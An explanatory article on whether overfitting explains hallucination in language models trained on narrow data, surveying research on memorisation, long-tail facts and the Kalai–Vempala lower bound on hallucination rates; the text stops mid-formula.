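# Overfitting and hallucination in large language models trained on narrow data

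## What overfitting, memorisation and hallucination mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. A popular explanation is overfitting, an older idea from statistics, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails on others. This explanation sounds most plausible for models trained on a narrow body of text, such as one company's documents or one branch of law. Whether it is correct depends on what "overfitting" and "hallucination" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

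### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers questions the same way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model should give a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". If the model has no search tool or document to draw on, the question is closed-book, and the model can answer only from what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

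During training, the model predicts each token of real text, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so predicting a false sentence in the corpus lowers it just as well as predicting a true one.

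Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, or medical or legal text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to produce more like the ones that score well. An epoch is one full pass over a training set. Developers usually make few passes over a web-sized corpus, but they are tempted to make many over a small one because a single pass offers so little text to learn from.

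### Overfitting

Developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that text too, to find out whether a model has learned anything general. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains why with the example of two students who prepare for an exam using past papers. Ellie memorises every answer. Irene has a poor memory but picks up the patterns and gets about 90% right. Ellie scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but she may be unable to answer new ones, while Irene may still get 90% of those right.

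The usual sign of overfitting is a gap between performance on training text and on held-out text. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small models for 60 epochs on samples of web text. The models then predicted 44% of tokens correctly in their training text and 28% in held-out text. But a gap alone does not prove harm. According to *Generalization*, the best predictive models in deep learning often do far better on their training data than on new data, and the error on new data is what ultimately matters. In the strict sense, overfitting means fitting the training examples in a way that worsens performance on new examples. It shows up when held-out loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling. In Zhang and colleagues' models, held-out accuracy began to drop at around the fifth epoch.

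In recent experiments with scarce data, held-out loss also falls at first and then rises as training continues. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 epochs on a small corpus reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16, and the loss rose for the rest of training. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) puts the turning point at roughly 9 to 14 epochs for a model of fixed size, and earlier for larger models.

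The point at which performance starts to worsen also depends on the measure. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models, one of which the developers fine-tuned for five epochs. Held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch and rose after every later one. But the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers improved until the second epoch when measured in single words, and until the third when measured in pairs of words. The developers diagnosed serious overfitting only at the fourth and fifth epochs, and chose two or three epochs for later runs.

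Held-out loss is also limited because the comparison assumes that the held-out text comes from the same source as the training text. *Generalization* states that without this assumption, or some other in its place, nothing follows about new data. If a developer holds back ten pages of a legal corpus, the loss on those pages measures how well the model predicts more of that corpus. It provides very little evidence about how the model will answer a question on medicine, so the usual test for overfitting does not cover a user who asks a narrowly trained model about something else.

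### Memorisation

Memorisation means storing information specific to one training example, whether or not this harms performance on new ones. The most familiar kind is verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a training passage word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to test for it. A common one is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether its continuation matches the original exactly.

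But a match may show only that the passage was easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may well continue with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is so common. The paper's stricter test checks whether a continuation is much more probable after its own opening than after openings drawn at random from the training data. For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the older test would label as memorised failed the stricter one. Common text can mislead even when each full sequence occurs only once in the training data. In one such collection, around 40% of the sequences counted as common.

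Counterfactual memorisation gets at the question more directly, by asking what the model would have done without the example. Zhang and colleagues define it for a training example x as follows:

mem(x) = (average of M(A(S), x) over training samples S that include x) − (average of M(A(S), x) over training samples S that leave x out)

Here A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from the sample S, and M is a measure of how well that model does on x. The formula takes the average performance on x when x is in the training set and subtracts the average performance when x is left out. The averages are taken over many samples and training runs so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. *TRAP* (2026) explains that whatever a model would learn about x from the rest of the data appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves the effect of x itself.

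The method requires a great deal of training. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training set for roughly 100 models and absent for roughly 300. Their performance measure, M, was the share of tokens predicted correctly. One news item written all in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that were not. A routine notice about new stock options scored under 0.04. Models predicted it about equally well whether or not they had trained on it, because the training data held many near-copies with a different company name.

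None of these definitions requires the model to perform worse. According to one line of theory, a model must memorise rare examples to predict well.

A model can store a sentence without being able to use the fact it states. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between episodic memory, which holds the contents of particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and they would like models to have only the second. Suppose that one training document states, "Ada Brandt was born in the village of Holm." A model may complete that sentence perfectly when given its first eight words and still name the wrong place when someone asks where Brandt comes from. It has a usable fact only if it answers correctly however the question is put. Counterfactual memorisation, as Zhang and colleagues measure it, cannot separate stored sentences from usable facts, because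 it scores only how well the model predicts the training text itself. The coverage of a fact, meaning its presence in the training data, therefore has to include the number of different wordings as well as the number of appearances.

### Hallucination

A hallucination, in the ordinary sense, is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each reply had the right form and carried no warning, but all three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

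Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination more broadly to include text that external evidence does not support, even if it is true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may be accurate, but they count it as a hallucination because the reference text does not contain it.

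Several fine-tuning studies define hallucination much more narrowly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They first ask the model each question several times, with varied examples in the prompt. They class a fact as known if the model always gets it right and unknown if it never does. They then leave some of the known facts out of the fine-tuning set and check how many the model still gets right afterwards. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a similar method with invented people. They teach a model a set of biographies, fine-tune it on other material, and test it on biographies from the set that they left out of the fine-tuning.

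These designs are good for studying damage to existing knowledge, but they would not detect an invented birthday for someone the model never had any information about. Kaplan and colleagues separate the errors they study from those that come from gaps left by pre-training. A rise in "hallucination" in such a study is a loss of old knowledge and is not evidence that the model fabricates more in general.

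### Calibration and rare facts

A weather forecaster's confidence is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, take this example from the statistician A. P. Dawid and point out that a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but not useful.

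Calibration has two meanings for language models. One compares a model's confidence in a statement with how often such statements are true. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) illustrates poor calibration of this kind with a model that confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry". The other compares the probability that a model produces a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text. Kalai and Vempala turn this second comparison into a formal measure. Neither kind of calibration guarantees true answers. A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its ignorance. If it then has to name one date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

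Birthdays, like many other facts, cannot be derived from a rule. A model can work out a sum that was not in its training data because arithmetic follows rules, but it cannot work out what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A few such facts appear very often in the training data, while a great many, known as the long tail, appear only once or a few times. A larger corpus does not necessarily shorten the tail. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

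### The common claim, and a company handbook

Recent surveys present overfitting as an established cause of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman list overfitting on task-specific data among the causes that arise in fine-tuning. They say that a model fine-tuned only on a narrow dataset becomes too sensitive to the patterns in it and may still produce an answer when a prompt falls outside that domain. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the single heading "Overfitting and Memorization" and define overfitting as memorising examples instead of learning general patterns. They give the example of an older model, GPT-2, reproducing long stretches of training text word for word, which they say can lead to very assertive false results. However, a passage repeated word for word is false only if the original was false or if it does not answer the question. They list fine-tuning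 on small datasets as a separate cause. Neither survey supports its claim about overfitting with a measurement of held-out loss.

A hypothetical example shows how much the claim conflates. A company fine-tunes a model on many passes through its staff handbook, then lets employees ask it questions.

A contractor asks how much notice to give. The model repeats the handbook's three-month notice clause word for word, but that clause covers only permanent staff, and contractors have different terms. The model has given memorised text instead of the right answer. The company could check this by fine-tuning again without the clause and seeing whether the answer changes.

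Someone else asks about sabbaticals, which the handbook never mentions. The model replies that employees may take six weeks after five years of service. Because the handbook has no sabbatical rule for the model to recall, the reply is a guess in the handbook's style. The base model might have made a similar one.

A third employee asks which country Aarhus is in. Before the fine-tuning, the model always answered Denmark, but now it answers Norway. This is lost knowledge, and the only one of these errors that Kaplan and colleagues would count as a hallucination.

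People describe all of these errors by saying that the model has "overfitted to the handbook". The company could test this by holding back some handbook pages from training and tracking the model's loss on them. If the loss rose, the model would be overfitting. But all of these errors could also occur while the loss was falling, because the loss measures how well the model predicts more handbook text, not how well it answers the three employees' questions. Stopping training a few epochs sooner, the standard remedy for overfitting, might fix the error about Denmark and make the model less likely to repeat the notice clause, but it would not supply a sabbatical policy.

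## Why memorising the training data is not the same as overfitting

The classic account of overfitting starts from noisy data. Suppose someone plots the prices of twenty flats against their floor area. Prices rise with area, but each one also reflects accidents, such as a seller in a hurry. A straight line misses most of the points by a little but predicts the next sale fairly well. A curve that passes through all twenty points has to bend sharply to reach the unusual ones, so it predicts badly between the points. On this account, storing the examples goes together with doing worse on new ones, and the remedy is to limit the model's complexity. If large neural networks worked this way, memorising its training text would make a language model less reliable on everything else.

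### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea on image recognition. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck" and there was no relationship between pictures and labels to learn. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures, but scored between 86% and 89% on new ones. On a much larger collection, with a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

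The network fitted its training data perfectly in both cases, but its performance was good in one and useless in the other, so the fit alone could not have caused the failure. The difference was in the labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every one, and its error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels. It stored the noise and still used whatever pattern was left. The usual ways of limiting a model's complexity improved accuracy on new pictures by only a few percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this is a puzzle for the classical theory because the set of models such a network can learn is not simple, and yet the network generalises well.

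### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Training on random labels shows that memorising need not do harm. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, went further and argued that for many natural kinds of data a learner has to memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy. The argument depends on such data having a long tail of rare groups. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species, angle and background. A few of these groups are common but a great many are rare, and a learner may do badly on a group until it has seen at least one example from it.

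In a made-up example, a learner sees 1,000 photographs and must then name the species in new ones. Common species account for 80% of all photographs. Another 10% show 100 uncommon species, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The last 10% show 10,000 very rare species, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.

The chance that a species with frequency α appears exactly once among n photographs is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. This is about 0.37 for an uncommon species and 0.0099 for a very rare one, so on average 37 uncommon species and 99 very rare ones appear in the training set exactly once.

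Memorising the name of an uncommon species from its only photograph improves accuracy, because one future photograph in 1,000 will show that species. Memorising all 37 such species adds 3.7 percentage points. Memorising the 99 very rare species adds only 0.1 points, so skipping them would barely lower accuracy. But the learner has only one photograph of each species and can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorise all 136 or lose almost 4 points.

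Feldman's theorem puts a general price on failing to memorise:

error of the learner ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of examples seen once that the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

E stands for the average over species, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a species given that it appeared exactly once. In the bird case, τ₁ is about 0.00028, and multiplying it by 136 gives the same 3.8 points. Feldman's own example has 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The example has ten classes, and even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%. A learner that fails to fit the examples that appear once loses around 7 percentage points.

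The argument also applies to wrong labels. If the only photograph of a species carries a doubtful name, that name may still be the best guess available, so the learner should store it. But if the species has many other photographs, the learner can work out the right name from those, and storing the wrong one may do harm, as in the classic account of overfitting.

Feldman measures memorisation counterfactually, as Zhang's later study does. The measure's average over the training data equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. That gap therefore measures memorisation, whether harmful or useful, though people often read it as a symptom of overfitting.

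Memorising does not help with species that never appeared in the training data, which make up nearly 14% of future photographs in the bird example. Feldman's optimal learner gives the recorded label for everything in its training set and its most probable guess for everything else. Many of those guesses will be wrong, but memorising does not cause the errors. They occur because the learner lacks data on unfamiliar items and must still name something.

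Experiments, mostly on images, support the idea that memorisation can improve accuracy on new data. In later work with Zhang, Feldman removed memorised examples from standard image collections, and accuracy on new images fell significantly. Accuracy is also lower with privacy-protecting training, which prevents a model from memorising single labels. Feldman cites models that reached 82.7% on one image test with such protection and 92.8% without it. Some of that gap may come from the noise these methods add, but another study found that accuracy drops on atypical images and outliers.

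*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory directly on language. Earlier research had assumed the theory was true and used it to explain why translation models hallucinate on memorised sentences. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

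### Language models memorise before they overfit

Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a list. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 103 million tokens of text. They measured memorisation as the share of training tokens that the model ranked first among all possible next tokens. They took overfitting to begin at the first epoch in which perplexity, a rescaled form of the loss, rose on held-out text. Larger models generally memorised a higher share before overfitting began, and needed fewer passes through the data to reach 90%. The models memorised nouns and numbers earlier than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because nouns and numbers help to identify a particular passage.

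The measure is crude because it counts easily predicted tokens as memorised, so a larger model scores higher simply by predicting English better. Tirumala and colleagues concede that it also doesn't account for the model's confidence or for duplicated text.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test, counting a string as memorised only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without that string ever reaches on it. They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages generated by grammar rules, which allowed them to draw unlimited held-out strings from the same source as the training data. At the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, the model had already memorised nearly all the training strings from a highly varied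 language and a sizeable share of those from a more repetitive one. Even stopping training at this point would therefore leave a model that has memorised training data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes overfitting as a sufficient condition for memorisation but "not a necessary condition".

Ghosh and colleagues view memorisation less favourably than Feldman does. They call it local overfitting to a single string, and found that a model needs less of it than ordinary training produces. When they temporarily dropped the strings that the model already predicted best, it memorised less, and its held-out loss was the same or lower. But their strings follow a grammar, so a model can learn much about one string from the others, which it can't do with people's birthdays.

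### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in this way. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Because random tokens contain no pattern, a model that allows a sequence to be encoded in fewer than 704 bits must have memorised some of it.

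The amount stored grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Increasing the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and finds 0.78. The number depends on the task and the type of model, but in each line of work capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size.

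Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, where general patterns do help. Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Held-out loss was highest when the dataset was about as large as that capacity. With more data, the models stored less about individual passages, and held-out loss fell. The researchers theorise that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

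A narrow corpus never creates that pressure, because the model has room to store all of it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention one such model whose training text takes up around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much. A staff handbook takes up less than a megabyte. The 3.6-gigabyte estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models, and a fine-tuned model already holds general patterns from pre-training, but the handbook would fit many times over even if the estimate were ten times too high.

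### A model that only repeats true text

If a model can memorise its training data and still predict well, more memorising might seem to prevent hallucination. A model that only reproduced sentences from a corpus of true sentences would write nothing false. On this view, false statements arise when a model generalises by blending or extending what it has learned.

The reasoning is sound, but it does not describe a model that answers questions, because people ask things that the corpus does not contain in that form. A pure memoriser can respond with the nearest stored sentence, which may be true but still the wrong answer. The handbook model did this when it gave a contractor the notice clause for permanent staff. A pure memoriser can also decline to answer. A lookup table that returns "I don't know" for every unlisted question never states a falsehood, but it cannot summarise a page or handle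 a reworded question.

A pure memoriser also fails as a language model, because it gives zero probability to every sentence outside its corpus and so has infinite loss on new text. A model that predicts new text must give some probability to sentences that are not in its corpus, and when those sentences state an unfamiliar person's birthplace, the false ones look as plausible as the true one. Kalai and colleagues show that errors arise in such a model even if its corpus is error-free, and Kalai and Vempala derive a lower limit on hallucination for calibrated models.

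*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a model that has seen every fact in training, which is possible in principle if the world has finitely many facts. If the true facts are rare among a vast number of plausible statements, a model with limited memory will still tend to accept many false statements as true.

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) made the best-known proposal to cure hallucination by memorising, in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They all worked at Lamini, which had a commercial interest in the answer because the paper presents the company's own Memory Tuning method and Lamini-1 model as the solution. *Getting the Facts Right*, a sympathetic outside account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, had invested in Lamini.

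Li and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and replaced the answers with random 32-character strings. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these pairs for 100 epochs, training only a LoRA adapter (a small set of added parameters) and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The training loss fell almost to zero, and answers to unrelated questions stayed mostly the same.

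It is unsurprising that the model could store the strings. A string of 32 random capital letters and digits holds about 165 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per adapter parameter on a smaller model, which may be an underestimate. At that rate, storing a thousand such strings would take about 83,000 parameters, and adapters for a model of this size usually have millions.

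Li and colleagues conclude that language models "easily fit random labels, while generalizing", but they measured the fitting and the generalizing on different tasks. In the image experiment, the new pictures belonged to the same task as the random labels, and accuracy on them fell to chance. In the language model experiment, the test questions were unrelated to the random strings, and the model could not have produced the random string belonging to a new question. Their other conclusion, that ordinary tests of generalisation do not reveal which models hallucinate, has better support. They report that a model with 0% accuracy on a precise recall task and one with 100% scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

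The sample answers from Li and colleagues show that memorising some facts does little to improve answers about others. When asked whether men and women have different numbers of ribs, the model trained on random strings answered that men have 2.3 to 3.4 more, and cited an anatomy journal. The model trained on true answers to other questions gave men 14 ribs and women 12. The original model had also been wrong about ribs, and neither kind of fine-tuning had included that question. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a cheese dip that has a random product number. A model could not know the number if it had been left out of training. Their method can correct the answers that a developer includes, but it does not help an employee who asks about sabbaticals if that answer was left out.

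### Facts and false confidence appear together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model as it learned facts and tracked its predictions about people absent from its training data. They invented a population, usually of 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. They chose the values at random, so a name did not help predict them. For each attribute they had 25 sentence patterns. They used 20 of these in a given person's training biographies and kept five for testing. A correct prediction in a test pattern therefore showed that the model could use the fact in a new sentence and not just repeat a memorised one.

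They compared the model's loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible for a model that knows nothing about individuals. For example, there were 100 subjects of study, so such a model can do no better than give each subject a probability of 1%, which means a loss of about 4.6. The baseline is the average of these losses over all six attributes.

The main model, with 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. It first picked up which values occur, and its loss quickly fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to connect names with attributes, and its accuracy rose from near zero.

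During the plateau, the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one, shifted towards the person's name when it was predicting an attribute. To test whether this shift mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model while supplying it with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model skipped the plateau.

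The researchers also measured the loss on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. Until the end of the plateau, this loss stayed close to the baseline, the lowest loss achievable on unseen people. Once the model began to learn facts about people in the training data, its loss on unseen people rose above the baseline because it gave high probability to specific wrong values. Zucchet and colleagues call these overconfident predictions about unseen people hallucinations. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so its probabilities gave some indication of whether it had been trained on a person.

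Whether this is overfitting depends on the held-out text. The loss fell on new biographies of people in the training data, so the usual test would have shown no problem. On biographies of people outside the training data, the loss rose while the training loss fell, which is the textbook sign of overfitting. Early stopping, the textbook remedy, is useless here because a developer would have to stop at the end of the plateau, when the model has learned nothing about any individual. Even a model whose loss on unfamiliar people stayed at the baseline would nearly always be wrong if it had to answer questions about them.

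The experiments used small models trained on artificial text, and most relied on a single training run. The biographies also included no examples of what to write when a fact is missing. The result shows what plain next-token training produces, but other kinds of training may produce something different.

Zucchet and colleagues next made some people appear more often than others. A moderate imbalance shortened the plateau, apparently because the model could learn how to look up a fact by name from a few frequent people and then do the same for everyone. A stronger imbalance worsened the results, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on the few frequent people. Imbalance also slowed the learning of facts about rare people. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned the celebrities' attributes but got only about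 half of the other people's attributes right.

Training on a small group first and then switching to the whole population avoided much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, this approach reached 94.9% accuracy. A model given the same amount of training on only 83,000 of them learned those almost perfectly, but its accuracy across all 128,000 was 63.3%.

In the last set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. It happened partly because training first had to undo the model's confident wrong predictions about them, which damaged what it already knew. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, known as replay, reduced the final damage and helped the model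 recover lost facts, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which suggests that the model could still look up facts by name but the stored facts had been corrupted. A tiny network without attention, trained on 8,192 pairs, behaved in much the same way. Fine-tuning on people already in the training data did not cause a collapse. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the celebrity model on the 120,000 people who had appeared less often, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

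## Facts seen only once and the lower limit on hallucination

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models that made confident wrong predictions about people missing from their training data. How often a model writes about unfamiliar facts depends partly on how many facts its training data lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a statistical method from the 1950s estimates how often they would come up. Kalai and Vempala used this method to derive a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate.

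### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a training set consists of ten statements about birthdays, three of them about invented people:

| Statement | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was born on 14 March | 4 |
| Marie Curie was born on 7 November | 3 |
| Ada Brandt was born on 2 May | 1 |
| Tomas Reyl was born on 19 August | 1 |
| Ines Okoro was born on 30 November | 1 |

Three of the ten statements appear exactly once, so the monofact rate is 30%. The Good–Turing estimate uses this share as the probability that the next birthday statement from the same source will not be on the list.

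We can see why by covering up one statement at a time and looking for it among the other nine. We always find another copy of the statements about Einstein and Curie, but never of the other three. So in three trials out of ten, the covered statement would be new to someone who had read only the rest.

Let p be the probability that the next statement from the source gives a particular fact. After n independent draws, the fact is still missing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected total probability of missing facts. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected monofact rate. The two amounts differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare fact. A very common fact adds almost nothing to either total because it nearly always appears many times. Over all facts, the two expected totals differ by at most 1/n, however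 common or rare the facts are.

The bird photographs in the previous section fit this result. Of 1,000 training photographs, 136 showed a species that appeared only once, and species missing from the training set made up nearly 14% of future photographs.

With only ten statements, the estimate can be far off by chance. With a million, the monofact rate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability, according to the error bound that Kalai and Vempala use.

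### The Kalai–Vempala theorem

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without any prompt. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, and η is the accepted risk that the lower limit fails. At 99% confidence, the last two terms are 300r and about 6.2/√n. With a million documents and a million false statements for every true one, they total less than 0.7 percentage points. The lower limit is then roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration, whatever the model's architecture or training method.

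To measure miscalibration, one sorts all possible statements into bins according to the probability that the model gives them. If the statements within each bin have equal model probability, then

miscalibration = ½ × the sum over bins of |share of real text − share of the model's output|

Suppose unseen statements actually make up 30% of future birthday statements, and a model puts seen statements in one bin and unseen ones in another. If 70% of its output falls in the seen bin and 30% in the unseen bin, it is perfectly calibrated and the lower limit on its hallucination rate is about 30%. If the split is 95% and 5%, miscalibration is ½ × (25 + 25) = 25 percentage points and the limit drops to about 5%. A pure memoriser produces nothing in the unseen bin, so its miscalibration is 30 points and the limit falls to zero.

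These probabilities apply to pieces of information, however the model words them, not to single tokens. Kalai and Vempala explain this choice with trigram models, older models that predict each word from the previous two. Trigram models are well calibrated token by token, but they mostly produce gibberish, so they state few plausible falsehoods.

The proof assumes an idealised world in which each training document contains at most one fact and all those facts are true. The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption, regularity, is that given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements are more likely than others, but it has a larger correction term.

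They chose an easy setting, without false training data or misleading prompts, because these would normally add errors. But they concede that some complications of real text, such as documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate of the share of real text that unseen statements make up. Calibration requires each bin to have roughly the same weight in the model's output as in real text. Within a bin that contains both seen and unseen statements, a calibrated model can shift weight from the unseen ones to the seen ones, but only very little, because unseen statements are so numerous and each is so improbable. Unseen statements therefore make up nearly the same share of the model's output as of real text, about 30% in the birthday example.

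Under regularity, nothing in the training data separates true unseen statements from false ones. If one in a million unseen statements is true, about one in a million of the model's guesses will be true, however it distributes them, so nearly all of the 30% consists of false statements.

Kalai and Vempala also show that this lower limit cannot be raised much in general. They describe an algorithm that memorises every training fact and spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly across the unseen statements. Although it would be useless as a language model, it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate.

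This argument does not depend on overfitting. A model that puts too much weight on its training facts and too little on everything else is miscalibrated in a way that lowers the limit. Miscalibration can also increase hallucination, as when a model gives too much weight to unseen statements.

### Whether giving up calibration would help

Kalai and Vempala show that a model can predict text well, as measured by its loss, without being calibrated, so good prediction does not force it to hallucinate. They alter an arbitrary language model so that it writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the other 1%. The altered model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its loss on a document rises by at most the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, which is very little for a document of several hundred tokens. The theorem does not rule out such a model because it is badly calibrated.

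Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identified "innovation" as the property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They define it as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its training data has missed enough. But under the same regularity assumption, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are true.

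The last step of the proof above does not assume that the model is calibrated. If 10% of a model's output is unseen statements and only one in a million of those is true, its expected hallucination rate is almost exactly 10%. Giving up calibration therefore lowers the hallucination rate only if the model produces fewer unseen statements.

One version of the original theorem rests on weaker assumptions, but its correction term grows with the size of the corpus and eventually cancels the bound. That left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not depend on corpus size, so more data alone would not eliminate it as long as the model keeps innovating.

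They point out that the framework ignores meaning and treats any statement that can occur in the source as a "fact". If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination. The result also depends heavily on regularity. Das and Srivastava describe earlier work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who proved in a different framework that an algorithm shown only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Kalai and colleagues reply that such work also shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid strings or fails to cover the full range of valid ones.

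### From writing statements to judging them

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues generalised the theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this imagined test come from real text and are all valid. The other half are errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. A language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

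err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

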